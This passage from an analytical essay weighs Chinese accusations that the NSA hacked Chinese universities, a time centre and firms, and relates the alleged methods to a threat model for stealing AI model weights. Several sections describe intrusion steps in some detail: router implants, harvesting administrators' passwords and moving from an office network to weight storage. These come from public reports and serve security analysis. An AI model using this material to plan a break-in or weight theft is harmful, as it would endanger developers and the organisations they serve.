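In 2013, Pangu Lab discovered a backdoor, a hidden way back into a computer, which it later called Bvp47. It published its findings in February 2022. Schneier (2022) writes in *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* that the company used tools released by the Shadow Brokers to link the backdoor to the Equation Group. Pangu counted 287 targets in 45 countries over more than ten years, and found that the hackers had used one victim in Japan as a relay for further attacks.

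A commenter on Schneier's post found 64 entries for China, including 15 in Taiwan, in the report, more than for any other country. The commenter understood that Pangu had taken the victims from the Shadow Brokers' files. If so, Pangu's count is not independent of the 2016 list and may include many of the same machines.

The leak helped Pangu because hacking tools have distinctive features, such as the way they encrypt messages or hide in memory. When a program found on a victim's computer shares several unusual features with a leaked tool, the same people probably wrote both. The leaked files are public, so anyone with a copy of the program can repeat the comparison, which makes Pangu's attribution easier to check than an accusation based on evidence that only a government has seen.

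But anyone can use a tool once it is public. The Shadow Brokers released their last large batch in April 2017. The next month, criminals or spies used one of the tools, EternalBlue, to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded payment. NotPetya, another global attack that year, also used leaked NSA tools. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put the damage from the two attacks in the billions of dollars. A leaked tool found on a Chinese server after April 2017 is therefore weak evidence that the NSA put it there.

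Pangu said it found Bvp47 in 2013, three years before the leak. The date matters a great deal because few people outside the NSA could have had the tool then. Readers can check who wrote it, but they have only Pangu's word that it was on a Chinese machine in 2013. Pangu also waited nine years to publish, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to accuse the NSA unless the government at least tolerated it.

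Use of an Equation Group tool before the Shadow Brokers leak does not prove that the NSA was behind an attack. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a hacking group that used a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. An hour later the group used it on an educational institution in Belgium. Researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own program, which exploited two Windows flaws that were zero-days at the time (flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them or has a fix).

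Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar worked on newer editions of Windows than the leaked one, so it probably did not come from the same source. The group also never used FuzzBunch, the software for managing the Equation Group's tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from captured network traffic, possibly after observing an Equation Group attack. It found less support for the alternatives, that the tools came from a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider. Symantec's press release, carried by Scoop as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, described the case as the first the company had seen of a group recovering tools "used against them", but the full report does not settle how Buckeye got them.

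If Buckeye did rebuild the tools from traffic, Chinese hackers had noticed an NSA attack on a network they could watch. This would be indirect evidence of an American operation against a Chinese target before April 2016. It would also mean that the NSA risks giving China a tool each time it uses one there. The agency might accept that risk for an unreleased AI model, but probably not for information it could get by testing a published one.

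The NSA has also reused other hackers' tools. Kaspersky found that the Equation Group had captured an exploit from the hackers behind Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, and used it on government users in Afghanistan. An investigator who relied on the exploit alone would have blamed the Aurora hackers. A tool is evidence of who wrote it, but to work out who used it, investigators need other evidence, such as the servers it contacts or mistakes by its operators. The same problem affects the 2022 Northwestern Polytechnical University case, in which Chinese investigators relied partly on matches with leaked NSA tools.

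### Why universities recur

Universities appear in the Snowden documents, on the Shadow Brokers' list and among Buckeye's victims, so they seem to attract hackers on both sides. Some, like Tsinghua, run networks that many other institutions depend on. Most have thousands of students and visitors who connect their own devices, and academics who dislike restrictions on what they can install. Universities also exchange data with institutions worldwide, so an unusual foreign connection attracts less attention there than at a bank.

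Some universities are also targets because of their research, particularly those that work for the military. But the public evidence seldom separates this motive from the others. In the Tsinghua case, the backbone network explains the targeting at least as well as the research does.

This history matters to commercial AI laboratories mainly because universities could be a way into them. A hacked server on a Chinese campus would let an intruder approach a Chinese company from a domestic address, which its security staff would have less reason to block. Laboratories also recruit from universities and work with them, and Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua. An intruder reading a professor's email could learn about a company's staff and projects, and use the professor's account to send a convincing message to someone inside. That would help with learning about a developer and perhaps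 with entering its office network, the first two of the four steps set out earlier.

Breaking into a university network would not be evidence that the NSA could reach an AI company's weights. A company has no students to accommodate, so it can decide which devices join its network. It also doesn't normally carry other people's traffic, so the NSA would gain less from each machine it entered. Tapping a backbone would be of little use too, because a careful developer would encrypt weights before moving them between sites.

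The age of the evidence is another reason for caution. Ben Buchanan, who has written about the NSA for the Hoover Institution, describes a "golden age of signals intelligence" in which America's adversaries had begun to communicate digitally but had not learned to protect themselves. The text messages and university servers of the 2000s belong to that period. Chinese organisations have since been able to learn from Snowden's files and the Shadow Brokers' tools.

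The closest modern equivalent of Tsinghua's network may be a cloud company that rents computers to several AI developers. As with a backbone, a single break-in could give an intruder access to many organisations, and some of the company's machines might hold model weights.

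## The hacking of Northwestern Polytechnical University

In September 2022 the Chinese government accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and gave an unusually detailed account of its evidence. The investigators described how the intruders got from the edge of the network to the administrators' passwords. An intruder at an AI company would need to take much the same steps to reach the model weights.

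Northwestern Polytechnical University specialises in aeronautics, astronautics and marine engineering, and answers to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It grew partly out of the air force engineering department of a military academy in Harbin. VICE World News reports that it helps the Chinese military develop drones, fighter jets and spacecraft. vpnMentor's *China says NSA used multiple cybersecurity tools in attacks against Chinese university* explains that the US government has put it on the Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting certain goods to listed organisations. The university is therefore a conventional target for a foreign intelligence agency, and spying on it would count as state espionage, which Washington permits, rather than commercial espionage.

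### From phishing emails to the NSA

Xi'an police received a report of an attack on the university in April 2022, according to the foreign ministry statement in 21ST's *西北工业大学遭网络攻击,源头是美国国家安全局* (2022). Staff and students had been getting emails disguised as invitations to academic events or scientific reviews and designed to steal their login details. The university announced the attack on 22 June, and the police confirmed that they had found malware from abroad and opened a case.

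China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, investigated the hack together and blamed TAO, the NSA's hacking unit. CVERC published the accusation on 5 September in *西北工业大学遭美国NSA网络攻击事件调查报告(之一)* (2022). On 13 September, Global Times (2022), a state-run newspaper, reported on one captured tool. CVERC gave most of its reasons for blaming TAO in a second report on 27 September, parts of which the newsletter Pekingnology translated in *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university, INFRASTRUCTURE, & ~80 countries*.

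The phishing emails may be unrelated to the NSA. CVERC's first report does not list phishing among the intruders' methods, although Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, presented the emails as an American attack on the day the report came out. Investigators could have found older malware from someone else while looking into the emails. This would explain why the university said in June that the attack had caused no significant leak, while CVERC said in September that an intruder had controlled the university's core servers.

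Albert Zhang of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told VICE World News that hundreds of fake accounts linked to the Chinese state were already blaming the NSA in the weeks before CVERC did. Zhang pointed out that such a campaign could accompany a true claim as easily as a false one.

### The route into the network

In CVERC's account, TAO first used two zero-days in SunOS, the American company Sun's operating system, to take over busy servers at universities and companies in countries neighbouring China. It then attacked the university through 54 relays and proxy servers in 17 countries, most of them near China, such as Japan and South Korea.

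In February 2025, Lina Lau, an Australian security researcher, pieced together the next steps from Chinese reports in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense*. In Lau's account, the intruders first took over a server on the edge of the university's network. They then placed a program called SECONDDATE on the routers that connected the university to the internet. When someone on campus opened a popular website, SECONDDATE diverted the connection to FOXACID, an NSA system that looked for a flaw in the visitor's browser and used it to infect the computer.

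Once inside, the intruders controlled machines through a program called NOPEN. Another tool, DRINKING TEA, recorded the passwords that administrators typed when they logged in to servers, which gave the intruders access to more machines. A third tool altered the logs to hide the intrusion.

CVERC also accused TAO of using stolen firewall passwords to enter the networks of Chinese telecommunications operators and look up people with "sensitive identities". The South China Morning Post reported this as the aim of the whole operation, and Caixin's *Alleged U.S. Cyberattack Targeted China’s Key Telecom Infrastructure* (2022) put the claim in its headline. If the claim is true, the university was only part of a larger effort. Tsinghua may similarly have interested the NSA because of the traffic it carried.

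### Tools that matched the leak

CVERC counted 41 hacking tools at the university. It found that 16 were identical to NSA tools published by the Shadow Brokers and that 23 were about 97 per cent similar, with different settings. The other two did not appear in the leak, but CVERC attributed them to TAO because they had to be used with other TAO tools. The total must include different versions of the same tool, because CVERC sorted the 41 into only 12 kinds and one backdoor came in 14 versions.

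As with Pangu's backdoor, the matches suggest that the NSA wrote the tools, but not necessarily that it used them, unless the infections came before the leak. CVERC's claim that some of them did is the most important in the case.

It is also one of the least documented. CVERC gave no dates for the early infections, and Lau found no further information about them in the Chinese reports. 360 Digital Security Group's survey of American hacking groups, *美相关 APT 组织分析报告*, omits the claim from its summary of the evidence. This is odd, because the survey uses the same argument to link a different set of attacks to the CIA. Even a reliable date would leave some doubt, because the hacking group Buckeye also used NSA tools before the leak.

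### Office hours and an operator's mistake

Some of the tools needed a person to give them commands, so the times of use show when the operators were at work. CVERC reported that 98 per cent of the activity took place between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. Beijing time, which it converted to 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the American east coast. It found no attacks on American weekends, over the three days of Memorial Day, on Independence Day or during the Christmas holidays.

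This pattern fits an American government office, but not as neatly as CVERC suggested. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in summer and 13 in winter, so CVERC's conversion is off by an hour for part of the year. Two of the three days of Memorial Day fall on a weekend, which CVERC had already counted, so the two specifically American holidays add only two working days without activity, unless the data cover several years. If the Independence Day in the data was in 2022, the lack of activity that day means little, because the university had announced the attack twelve days earlier.

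American working hours explain the timing of the intrusions better than a preference for working at night in China, when fewer administrators are watching. Intruders from any country might have that preference, but they would probably have worked at weekends too. A careful impostor could keep Washington hours, however, and CVERC did not publish the logs that would let others check the pattern.

While using a server in South Korea to try to take control of a device inside the university, one operator failed to change a setting in a script before running it. The resulting error message exposed a file path on the attacker's computer containing "autoutils", which CVERC identified as the name of TAO's tool directory.

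The message is worded like an error from the programming language Perl and refers to autoutils as a file, not a directory. CVERC and Lau call the script a "PY" or "Pyscript" tool, which suggests Python instead. This mismatch is slight evidence that the message is real, since a forger would probably have made the explanation match the message. But the message shows only that someone was running the NSA's toolkit. If the leaked kit contains the same file, as seems likely, anyone using that kit could trigger the same error.

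CVERC dated the mistake to 16 May but blanked out the year. 360 puts it at 5:36 Beijing time. Read as 24-hour time, that is 5:36 p.m. on 15 May in Washington, after the office hours that CVERC described. In 2022, 15 May was a Sunday, so if CVERC was right that nobody attacked at weekends, the mistake happened in an earlier year. Pekingnology's translation gives the time as 5:36 p.m. in Beijing, which would be before dawn in Washington and would not rule out 2022.

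The language evidence is the weakest. CVERC wrote that the attackers used American English, English-language software and American keyboards. Many people outside the United States, including many programmers, use these too, and the American layout is standard on keyboards sold in China. These settings are also easy to change. CVERC gave no example of the attackers' English, and 360 dropped this argument from its summary as well.

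### Cover companies, contracts and names

CVERC traced some of the servers to two companies, Jackson Smith Consultants and Mueller Diversified Systems, which it called NSA fronts. According to CVERC, they bought internet addresses in Egypt, the Netherlands and Colombia from Terremark, an American hosting firm, and rented servers. It also said that a TAO employee had used the name "Amanda Ramirez" to buy a domain name and a security certificate for FOXACID. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that investigators had traced the hack to an employee using this pseudonym, but CVERC linked the name only to the purchases, which don't show who carried out the hack.

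CVERC published no payment records linking these companies to the NSA. Such records would be strong evidence because they are much harder to fake than a keyboard setting. CVERC listed four IP addresses from which TAO supposedly controlled the relays, but removed the last part of each, so outsiders can't look up who used them. It also placed FOXACID in the United States in one passage and Colombia in another. Both could be true if the system had more than one server, but CVERC did not explain the discrepancy.

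CVERC said it had identified 13 people who had attacked China from inside the United States. It also said it held more than 60 contracts that the NSA had made with American telecommunications companies through front companies, and more than 170 electronic documents. In the first report, these figures refer to TAO's attacks on Chinese networks in general, but later coverage, including the South China Morning Post's, tied the 13 people to the university hack.

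Investigators could not have found such contracts on a hacked router in Xi'an. They would have needed a source at one of the companies, an intrusion of their own in the United States, or another leak. Any of these would be a good reason to keep the contracts secret, but other people can't be persuaded by contracts they haven't seen.

CVERC named only one NSA official, Robert Joyce, who ran TAO from 2013 to 2017 and whose career was already public. Its detailed list of TAO's departments does not show inside knowledge either, because 360 cites public sources, including Wikipedia, for much of the same material. CVERC gave the operation's code name as "shotXXXX", with the ending hidden. The prefix may follow an NSA naming habit, since the agency's operation against Huawei was called Shotgiant. But that name had been public since 2014, so someone inventing a code name could have copied the prefix.

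A year later, in September 2023, Chinese state media announced another identification. A Global Times article, reposted by Dissent (2023) as *Identity of NSA hacker behind cyberattack on China's leading aviation university identified*, credited samples of SECONDDATE and help from partners in other countries. The state broadcaster did not make clear whether investigators had identified one operator or several, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing says it uncovered US National Security Agency operatives behind cyberattack*. A program does not normally contain its user's name, so the investigators must have had other evidence, perhaps records from a server abroad. They again published no names. In April 2025, however, Beijing named alleged NSA agents when it accused the US of cyberattacks related to the Asian Winter Games, according to *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks,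 names alleged NSA agents*.

### The 140 gigabytes

The most widely quoted number in the case, 140 GB of stolen data, refers to attacks across China rather than to the university. The first CVERC report states that TAO carried out more than ten thousand attacks on targets within China "in recent years", took control of tens of thousands of devices and stole over 140 GB of high-value data. Its later section on the university gives no total. *Cyberattack on Xi'an university traced to NSA in US* (Cui, 2022), in the state newspaper China Daily, also ties the figure to attacks across China.

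Other coverage could easily mislead readers. Hong Kong Free Press' *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022), an AFP report, gives the 140 GB figure straight after describing the break-in at the university, and places the tens of thousands of captured devices on the university's networks. It also says TAO received help from groups in Europe and South Asia, whereas in the Chinese text the investigators received that help.

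Spread over ten thousand attacks, 140 GB averages about 14 MB per attack. The investigators may have missed much of the theft, since the intruders erased logs and encrypted what they took. But the small average fits what CVERC says TAO stole: the configuration of key network devices, network-management data, and data on operations and maintenance. The investigators also found evidence of stolen passwords, intercepted traffic, logs and key files. These files are small and useful mainly for going further into a network or staying there.

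CVERC's first report does not mention stolen aircraft designs or weapons research. Lau writes that the NSA allegedly took "classified research data", and SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* repeats the claim. Lau also says three of the tools were made to extract files from telecommunications and defence research systems, while CVERC describes them as made only for telecommunications operators. Lau drew on other Chinese reports too, so the claim may come from one of them. An intruder with administrators' passwords at a defence university would surely have looked at its research, but nobody has published evidence of what, if anything, the NSA took.

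### Old tools and the question of dates

*Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2022) reports that some researchers doubted the accusation because one of the tools CVERC cited was more than ten years old and had been public for over five. Such a tool seems an unlikely choice for an NSA attack on an important target, since security companies had already studied it.

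The objection works only if the attack took place in 2022, since investigators would expect to find old tools after an older break-in. CVERC named Joyce as head of TAO "during" the theft, which puts at least some of it between 2013 and 2017. It also claimed that some infections came before the leak. The equipment also suggests an earlier date, since the intruders attacked SunOS servers and PIX firewalls, which Cisco stopped selling in 2008. Lau said on X that the attacks had clearly begun far earlier than 2022, according to The Washington Times.

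This answer makes the accusation more believable but less current. The evidence suggests that the NSA could break into a Chinese defence university's network in the mid-2010s, but it shows little about what the agency could do in 2022. CVERC may have hidden the year of the operator's mistake to conceal how long its investigators had been watching, or to avoid admitting how long the intruders had gone unnoticed.

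Others questioned whether China had found anything itself. Jamil Jaffer, founder of the National Security Institute at George Mason University, told The Washington Times (2023) that the accusation relied on old information, some of it released by Snowden. Peter Koop, a Dutch researcher, said SECONDDATE was an attack method, not spyware, and that China might be guessing that the NSA had used it. The Stack, a technology news site, complained that the first report gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check their systems for the same intruder. Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking* reports similar criticism of Chinese accusations in general.

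Lau's reconstruction partly answers Koop because it lists digital fingerprints of a SECONDDATE file. A fingerprint identifies one exact file, so an investigator with a suspicious file can check whether it is the same. A match would show that the program exists, but not that it was on the university's routers. Lau also lists dozens of server addresses, whose endings the Chinese investigators removed, and warns that no independent source has verified the allegations.

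Chinese security companies deny that they only recycle American leaks. In the article *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog*, the Chinese firm Antiy says it saw machines in China contacting the Equation Group's servers in 2013, three years before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In 2016 it also published an analysis of Equation Group malware for Solaris, the later name of SunOS. The article does not discuss the university, but it makes it more plausible that Chinese investigators had their own samples of this kind of tool.

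When the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, was asked about the university in 2023, he said, "We don't talk about our operations." In 2025 a senior official answered questions about Lau's work by criticizing Chinese hacking at length, but did not issue a denial. American agencies rarely deny individual operations, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence of NSA involvement.

The NSA probably did break into the university before the leak. It is a plausible target, the tools are almost certainly the NSA's, and an invented case would probably not have dated the theft so many years back. China still holds the documents that could prove the break-in. SecurityWeek cautions that skilled hackers plant false clues, which is possible here too, but an impostor would have had to use the NSA's tools and imitate its working hours and mistakes over a long period, for no obvious benefit.

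### From a defence university to an AI developer

An AI company founded in the past few years is unlikely to run SunOS servers or PIX firewalls, so the tools used in Xi'an would be of little use against it. The method would be more useful. Routers and firewalls seldom run security software, as Lau points out, and keep few records, which makes them good places to hide in any network. Engineers at AI companies also log in to their training machines remotely, often with SSH, one of the systems from which DRINKING TEA collected passwords.

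The Xi'an case best illustrates the move from the second to the third of the four steps towards stealing a model, when the intruder gets from the office network to the systems that matter. An intruder at an AI developer would want what TAO allegedly took from the university: the map of the network, the administrators' passwords and the records of how staff maintain the servers. With these, it could find the machines that store the weights and perhaps log in as someone allowed to read them. The stolen passwords would be much less useful if the developer also required a physical security key.

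The case offers much less support for the last step, moving a model out of the network. A 600-gigabyte model is more than four times as large as everything CVERC accused TAO of taking from all of China over several years. TAO may never have wanted more, because passwords and configurations are valuable in small amounts. But the published evidence does not show it moving a file that large out of a Chinese network.

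## The National Time Service Center and other Chinese accusations since 2023

On 19 October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, the institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that keeps the country's standard time. The alleged intrusion ran from 2022 to 2024. If true, the accusation is better evidence of what the NSA can do now than the break-in at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which probably took place in the 2010s.

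The time centre supplies "Beijing Time" to banks, phone networks, power companies and the defence sector. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* compares the centre to the US Naval Observatory and describes its ground-based timing system as essentially a backup to China's satellite navigation. Armed forces depend on precise timing, so a foreign intelligence agency would have ordinary military reasons to be interested in the centre.

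### From a phone to the firewall

The state broadcaster CGTN relayed the ministry's account in *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025). From March 2022 the NSA allegedly used a flaw in a foreign smartphone brand's messaging service to take over staff phones. In April 2023 it used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it allegedly attacked several internal networks with 42 "specialized cyber weapons" and tried to enter the timing system to plant the means of paralysing or destroying it.

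China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a companion report on the same day. According to the report, the hackers took over more than ten phones, including one that belonged to a network administrator. In September 2022 they got the login for an office computer from that phone. From April to August 2023 they logged in to the computer more than 80 times through an anonymising network and explored the centre's systems from there.

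In August 2023 the hackers installed an early version of their program on a computer used to manage the network. They had to switch off the antivirus software before each session. In spring 2024 they brought in a more complete set of tools: one program to stay hidden and load the others, one to carry encrypted traffic, and one to collect data. In May and June they used the same computer to attack the firewall and the server that checks who may go online. CNCERT dated data thefts to 13 June and 13 July, the second slightly after the ministry's end date.

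CNCERT linked the phones to Operation Triangulation, a campaign that Kaspersky exposed on 1 June 2023. That campaign attacked iPhones through iMessage, as Antiy explains, so the unnamed foreign brand is almost certainly Apple. Kaspersky did not say who was behind Triangulation. Its research supports the claim that someone was hacking iPhones this way at the time, but not that staff at the time centre were among the victims.

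CNCERT reached the number 42 by adding up programs, modules and malicious files, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. CNCERT described only three main programs, one of which loaded 25 of the modules. CVERC had counted in a similar way in the university case.

The sabotage claim has the least support. CNCERT repeated that the hackers had tried to attack the timing system, but its step-by-step account ends at the firewall and the login server. The steps it described fit spying as well as sabotage. The foreign ministry has nevertheless since stressed sabotage more than any other part of the accusation.

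An AI developer has the same weakness, because its administrators' phones are harder to protect than a server room. The operation's slow pace, like that of the Huawei operation, is less encouraging for anyone hoping to steal model weights. The hackers took about 26 months to get from the first phone to the firewall, though they may have had no reason to hurry.

### The case against the NSA

In its post, the ministry said it had evidence but provided none, according to an AP report in Manila Bulletin (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025) also reported that the ministry had released no forensic samples or indicators of compromise. The Record first reported something similar, then corrected its story to acknowledge CNCERT's analysis.

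CNCERT published some addresses of the servers that controlled the attack between August 2023 and May 2024. Security companies outside China can search their own records for connections to these servers, which makes this part of the accusation easier to check than CVERC's 2022 list of partly deleted addresses.

The main argument for blaming the NSA is that the data-collection program closely resembles DanderSpritz, a toolkit that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The resemblance alone would prove little because the toolkit is public, but CNCERT also found differences. The modules had creation dates from 2016 to 2018, instead of 2012 and 2013, and new functions that imitated a user's clicks and logins to fool antivirus software. Adding such functions is hard without the source code, which was largely missing from the leak. The author therefore more likely had the original code, which points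 to the NSA.

This reasoning has gaps. A programmer can fake a file's creation date, and a skilled group could have rebuilt parts of the toolkit, as Symantec thought Buckeye might have done. Other researchers would need the files themselves to judge how close the resemblance is. Malpedia's *DanderSpritz*, an entry in an independent catalogue of malware, lists CNCERT's report among its references. That suggests that specialists consider the comparison relevant, but not that they have tested it.

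CNCERT's other two technical arguments are weaker. It found that the program for staying hidden started itself through the same part of the Windows registry as Equation Group tools, but many unrelated hackers use that technique. It also described the malware's several layers of encryption, built from standard methods, as an upgrade on the NSA's older tool NOPEN, but a difference from NOPEN does little to tie the malware to it.

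The timing of the attacks is also weak evidence of who carried them out. According to CGTN, most took place between midnight and dawn in Beijing, which is roughly the afternoon in Washington. But the two thefts that CNCERT timed precisely both happened at 9 a.m. in Beijing, which is 9 p.m. in Washington, and the second was on a Friday night there.

On balance the break-in probably happened, and the NSA is the most likely culprit because of the target and the modified toolkit.

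The American replies gave no evidence for or against the accusation. An NSA official told Nextgov/FCW that the agency "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations." The US embassy in Beijing called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks but did not address the time centre.

### Accusations about research bodies and technology firms

The Wuhan case came first, in July 2023. The Record's *China accuses U.S. of hacking earthquake monitoring equipment* reports that Global Times, citing the local police, said American hackers with "governmental backgrounds" were suspected of planting a Trojan, a malicious program that poses as a harmless one, in the equipment of an earthquake monitoring station. Earthquake data can also help detect underground nuclear tests, so an intelligence agency might well want it.

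In December 2024 CNCERT accused an unnamed, suspected US intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a materials research institute and an energy technology company. CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks* notes that CNCERT calls itself non-governmental, while the state newspaper China Daily says a ministry leads it. The following month CNCERT released a report on each case, according to Global Times.

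In April 2025, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents over attacks on the Asian Winter Games. They also accused the three of taking part in attacks on Huawei, Reuters reported in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*. Later that month, CNCERT accused the US of attacking a supplier of commercial encryption. Hristovska (2025) traces that attack to a flaw in the company's customer-management software in *China Accuses US of Hacking Major Encryption Firm*.

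In August 2025 China Daily (2025) reported claims that hackers had breached two defence companies. They allegedly stole the email of 11 people at one, including senior managers. At the other, which works on communications and satellite internet, they infected more than 300 devices and searched for terms such as "military network", according to Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese reports.

| Date | Accuser | Victim | Alleged method | Evidence published | US response |
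|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Wuhan police, through state media | Wuhan Earthquake Monitoring Center | Trojan in network equipment | None | None known |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | CNCERT | Advanced-materials research institute | Flaw in document-management software, then Trojans on 276 computers | Dated steps and some proxy addresses | No immediate comment from the NSA or Cyber Command |
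| December 2024 and January 2025 | CNCERT | Smart-energy and digital information company | Flaws in Microsoft Exchange, then backdoors at the company and its subsidiaries | A notice, then a report | No immediate comment from the NSA or Cyber Command |
| April 2025 | Harbin police | Asian Winter Games, with Huawei also mentioned | Attacks on information systems | Names of three alleged NSA agents | No reply from the US embassy |
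| April 2025 | CNCERT | Commercial encryption supplier | Flaw in customer-management software | A report | None known |
| August 2025 | Report in state media | Two defence-industry companies | Email theft at one, over 300 infected devices at the other | Dates, proxy locations and search terms | None known |

The materials institute is the best documented of these cases. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) reproduces CNCERT's account, in which the hackers stole an administrator's password through the document system in August 2024. In November they used the system's software updates to send Trojans to staff computers. The Trojans searched for files containing chosen keywords, which were different each time, and then deleted themselves.

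CNCERT's details make the break-in credible, but its reasons for blaming the United States are weak. The main backdoor was a common open-source tool that anyone could download. The proxy servers it listed were in Germany, Romania and the Netherlands. CNCERT also found that most of the activity matched an American working day and that none of it fell on a major US holiday. But it gave only five dates for specific actions by the hackers, and so few dates could easily miss every holiday by chance. The hackers also installed the backdoor at noon in Beijing, when it was midnight in Washington.

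The attack on the satellite company looks very similar. It ran from July to November 2024 and involved proxies in Romania and the Netherlands, programs that existed only in memory, hundreds of infected devices and keyword searches. The same hackers may well have carried out both attacks. If so, evidence about either one would help identify who was behind the other. But neither account describes a tool that only the NSA would have had.

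The hackers allegedly took 4.98 GB from the materials institute in three thefts, less than 1 per cent of the size of a 600 GB model. They sought documents on employees' computers, and a keyword search would not find a file of weights.

CNCERT said the stolen files held commercial information and intellectual property. If an American agency took them, the theft would test Washington's claim that it does not spy to help American companies. But CNCERT offered no evidence that any American company received the files, and advanced materials have many military uses.

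### No AI developer among the official victims

None of these official accusations names an AI developer. The closest claim comes from 360, the private security company that worked with CVERC on the university case. According to China Daily, 360 found that extensive attacks on DeepSeek at the end of January 2025 came from internet addresses that all traced to the United States.

American addresses are weak evidence against the US government, because people anywhere can rent American servers. A government agency would also have good reason to avoid American addresses. In the materials case, none of the proxies CNCERT listed was in the United States. DeepSeek had also just become world-famous, which would attract criminals and pranksters as well as spies.

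In August 2026 the foreign ministry raised the time centre again, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026). The article also quotes an unnamed expert who said that a group called NightEagle targets Chinese companies working on AI and large language models. A private security firm, not the government, first made the claim about NightEagle.

No AI developer appears on the official list, but this is only weak evidence that the NSA has not hacked one. CNCERT did not name most of the victims it reported, and AI companies seeking customers abroad have little to gain from announcing a break-in. Chinese authorities may also prefer not to reveal to foreign agencies what they have detected.

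### How far to trust the accusations

The best-known critique of the Chinese accusations is a February 2024 study by SentinelOne, an American security company. The company traced the campaign to July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned Chinese hacking. Global Times mentioned the NSA only twice in 2021, but in 2022 it mentioned the agency 24 times in connection with hacking tools or operations.

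SentinelOne found that Chinese accusations up to 2023 mostly recycled leaked American documents. One review by an industry alliance had almost 150 citations, fewer than a third of them to Chinese security companies. After the middle of 2023, according to SentinelOne, the accusers stopped offering technical evidence. Its main example was the Wuhan case, in which Global Times cited a report from CVERC and 360 that had not been published. State media also promised a report exposing a secret American reconnaissance system, but it had not been published either.

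Antiy, whose reports made up much of what SentinelOne criticised, replied at length. It accused SentinelOne of treating packet captures, recordings of the traffic between an infected computer and its controllers, as the only real evidence. Antiy pointed to malicious programs it had itself collected on four operating systems and to the decryption keys it had published. It also noted that copies of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, recorded details of the machines they had passed through, so Antiy could identify infected computers in China from its own collection.

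This is a good answer to the charge that Chinese companies can only copy others, but a poor one to the charge about timing. Antiy admitted that Chinese companies had often finished the main part of a report early and were "just waiting for the opportunity to publish". In June 2023, for example, it released its analysis of an old iPhone sample eight days after Kaspersky's report on Triangulation. Antiy also said it had told the Chinese authorities that the United States had not developed WannaCry, though it would have been easy to slant that conclusion against the United States.

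SentinelOne itself thought the data stayed out of public view because of Chinese policy, probably secrecy laws, and not a lack of skill. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the company, told Dark Reading that the data probably exists somewhere in China, though it might not prove the claims. If he is right, outsiders can infer less about the strength of a case from thin evidence in a Chinese report than from thin evidence in a report by a company free to publish.

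SentinelOne's judgement is also becoming dated, because it predates CNCERT's reports on the materials institute and the time centre, as well as the reconstruction of the university case that SecurityWeek covered in 2025. The quality of the evidence now varies a lot between cases. The time-centre report includes server addresses and a detailed comparison of code, while the public had no evidence from Wuhan to examine.

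The timing of the accusations looks political. CNCERT's notice of December 2024 came while American officials were blaming China for a major attack on telecommunications carriers. The Harbin police named the alleged agents during a trade war. The time-centre accusation came two months after more than a dozen allied countries blamed three Chinese technology companies for spying on infrastructure around the world. The foreign ministry's statement of August 2026 came a day after the FBI and the Justice Department announced they had seized internet domains from a group they called Chinese state hackers.

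However, Washington accuses China of hacking so often that a Chinese accusation on almost any date would follow an American one. The timing is good evidence of why Beijing publishes a case when it does, but much weaker evidence about whether the case is real, particularly when the alleged hacking took place a year or more earlier.

Western governments also withhold evidence, as American officials did over Huawei and the House committees did over Chinese AI companies, but their practice differs from China's. The allied advisory of August 2025, posted by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, describes how the hackers alter routers to keep their access. It also notes that their activity partly overlaps with that of groups security companies were already tracking under names such as Salt Typhoon and GhostEmperor. The Record pointed out that the time-centre accusation had no such backing from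 China's allies or from private companies.

The FBI also made its August 2026 claims in an affidavit, a sworn statement to a court. *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that the FBI alleged a series of hacking operations since 2018. An agent who lies in an affidavit risks prosecution, a risk the MSS does not face when it posts on WeChat. But an affidavit presents only one side, and the accused hackers are unlikely to contest it in an American court. China's foreign ministry dismissed the affidavit as lacking evidence, much as American commentators dismiss China's accusations.

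Political motives don't make an accusation false. The MSS had a political motive for bringing up Huawei in 2023, but the break-in it described almost certainly happened. SentinelOne gives another example: starting in mid-2023, the MSS published four accounts of catching foreign spies, three of which involved alleged US spies. American officials later confirmed one of those three to the press, speaking off the record.

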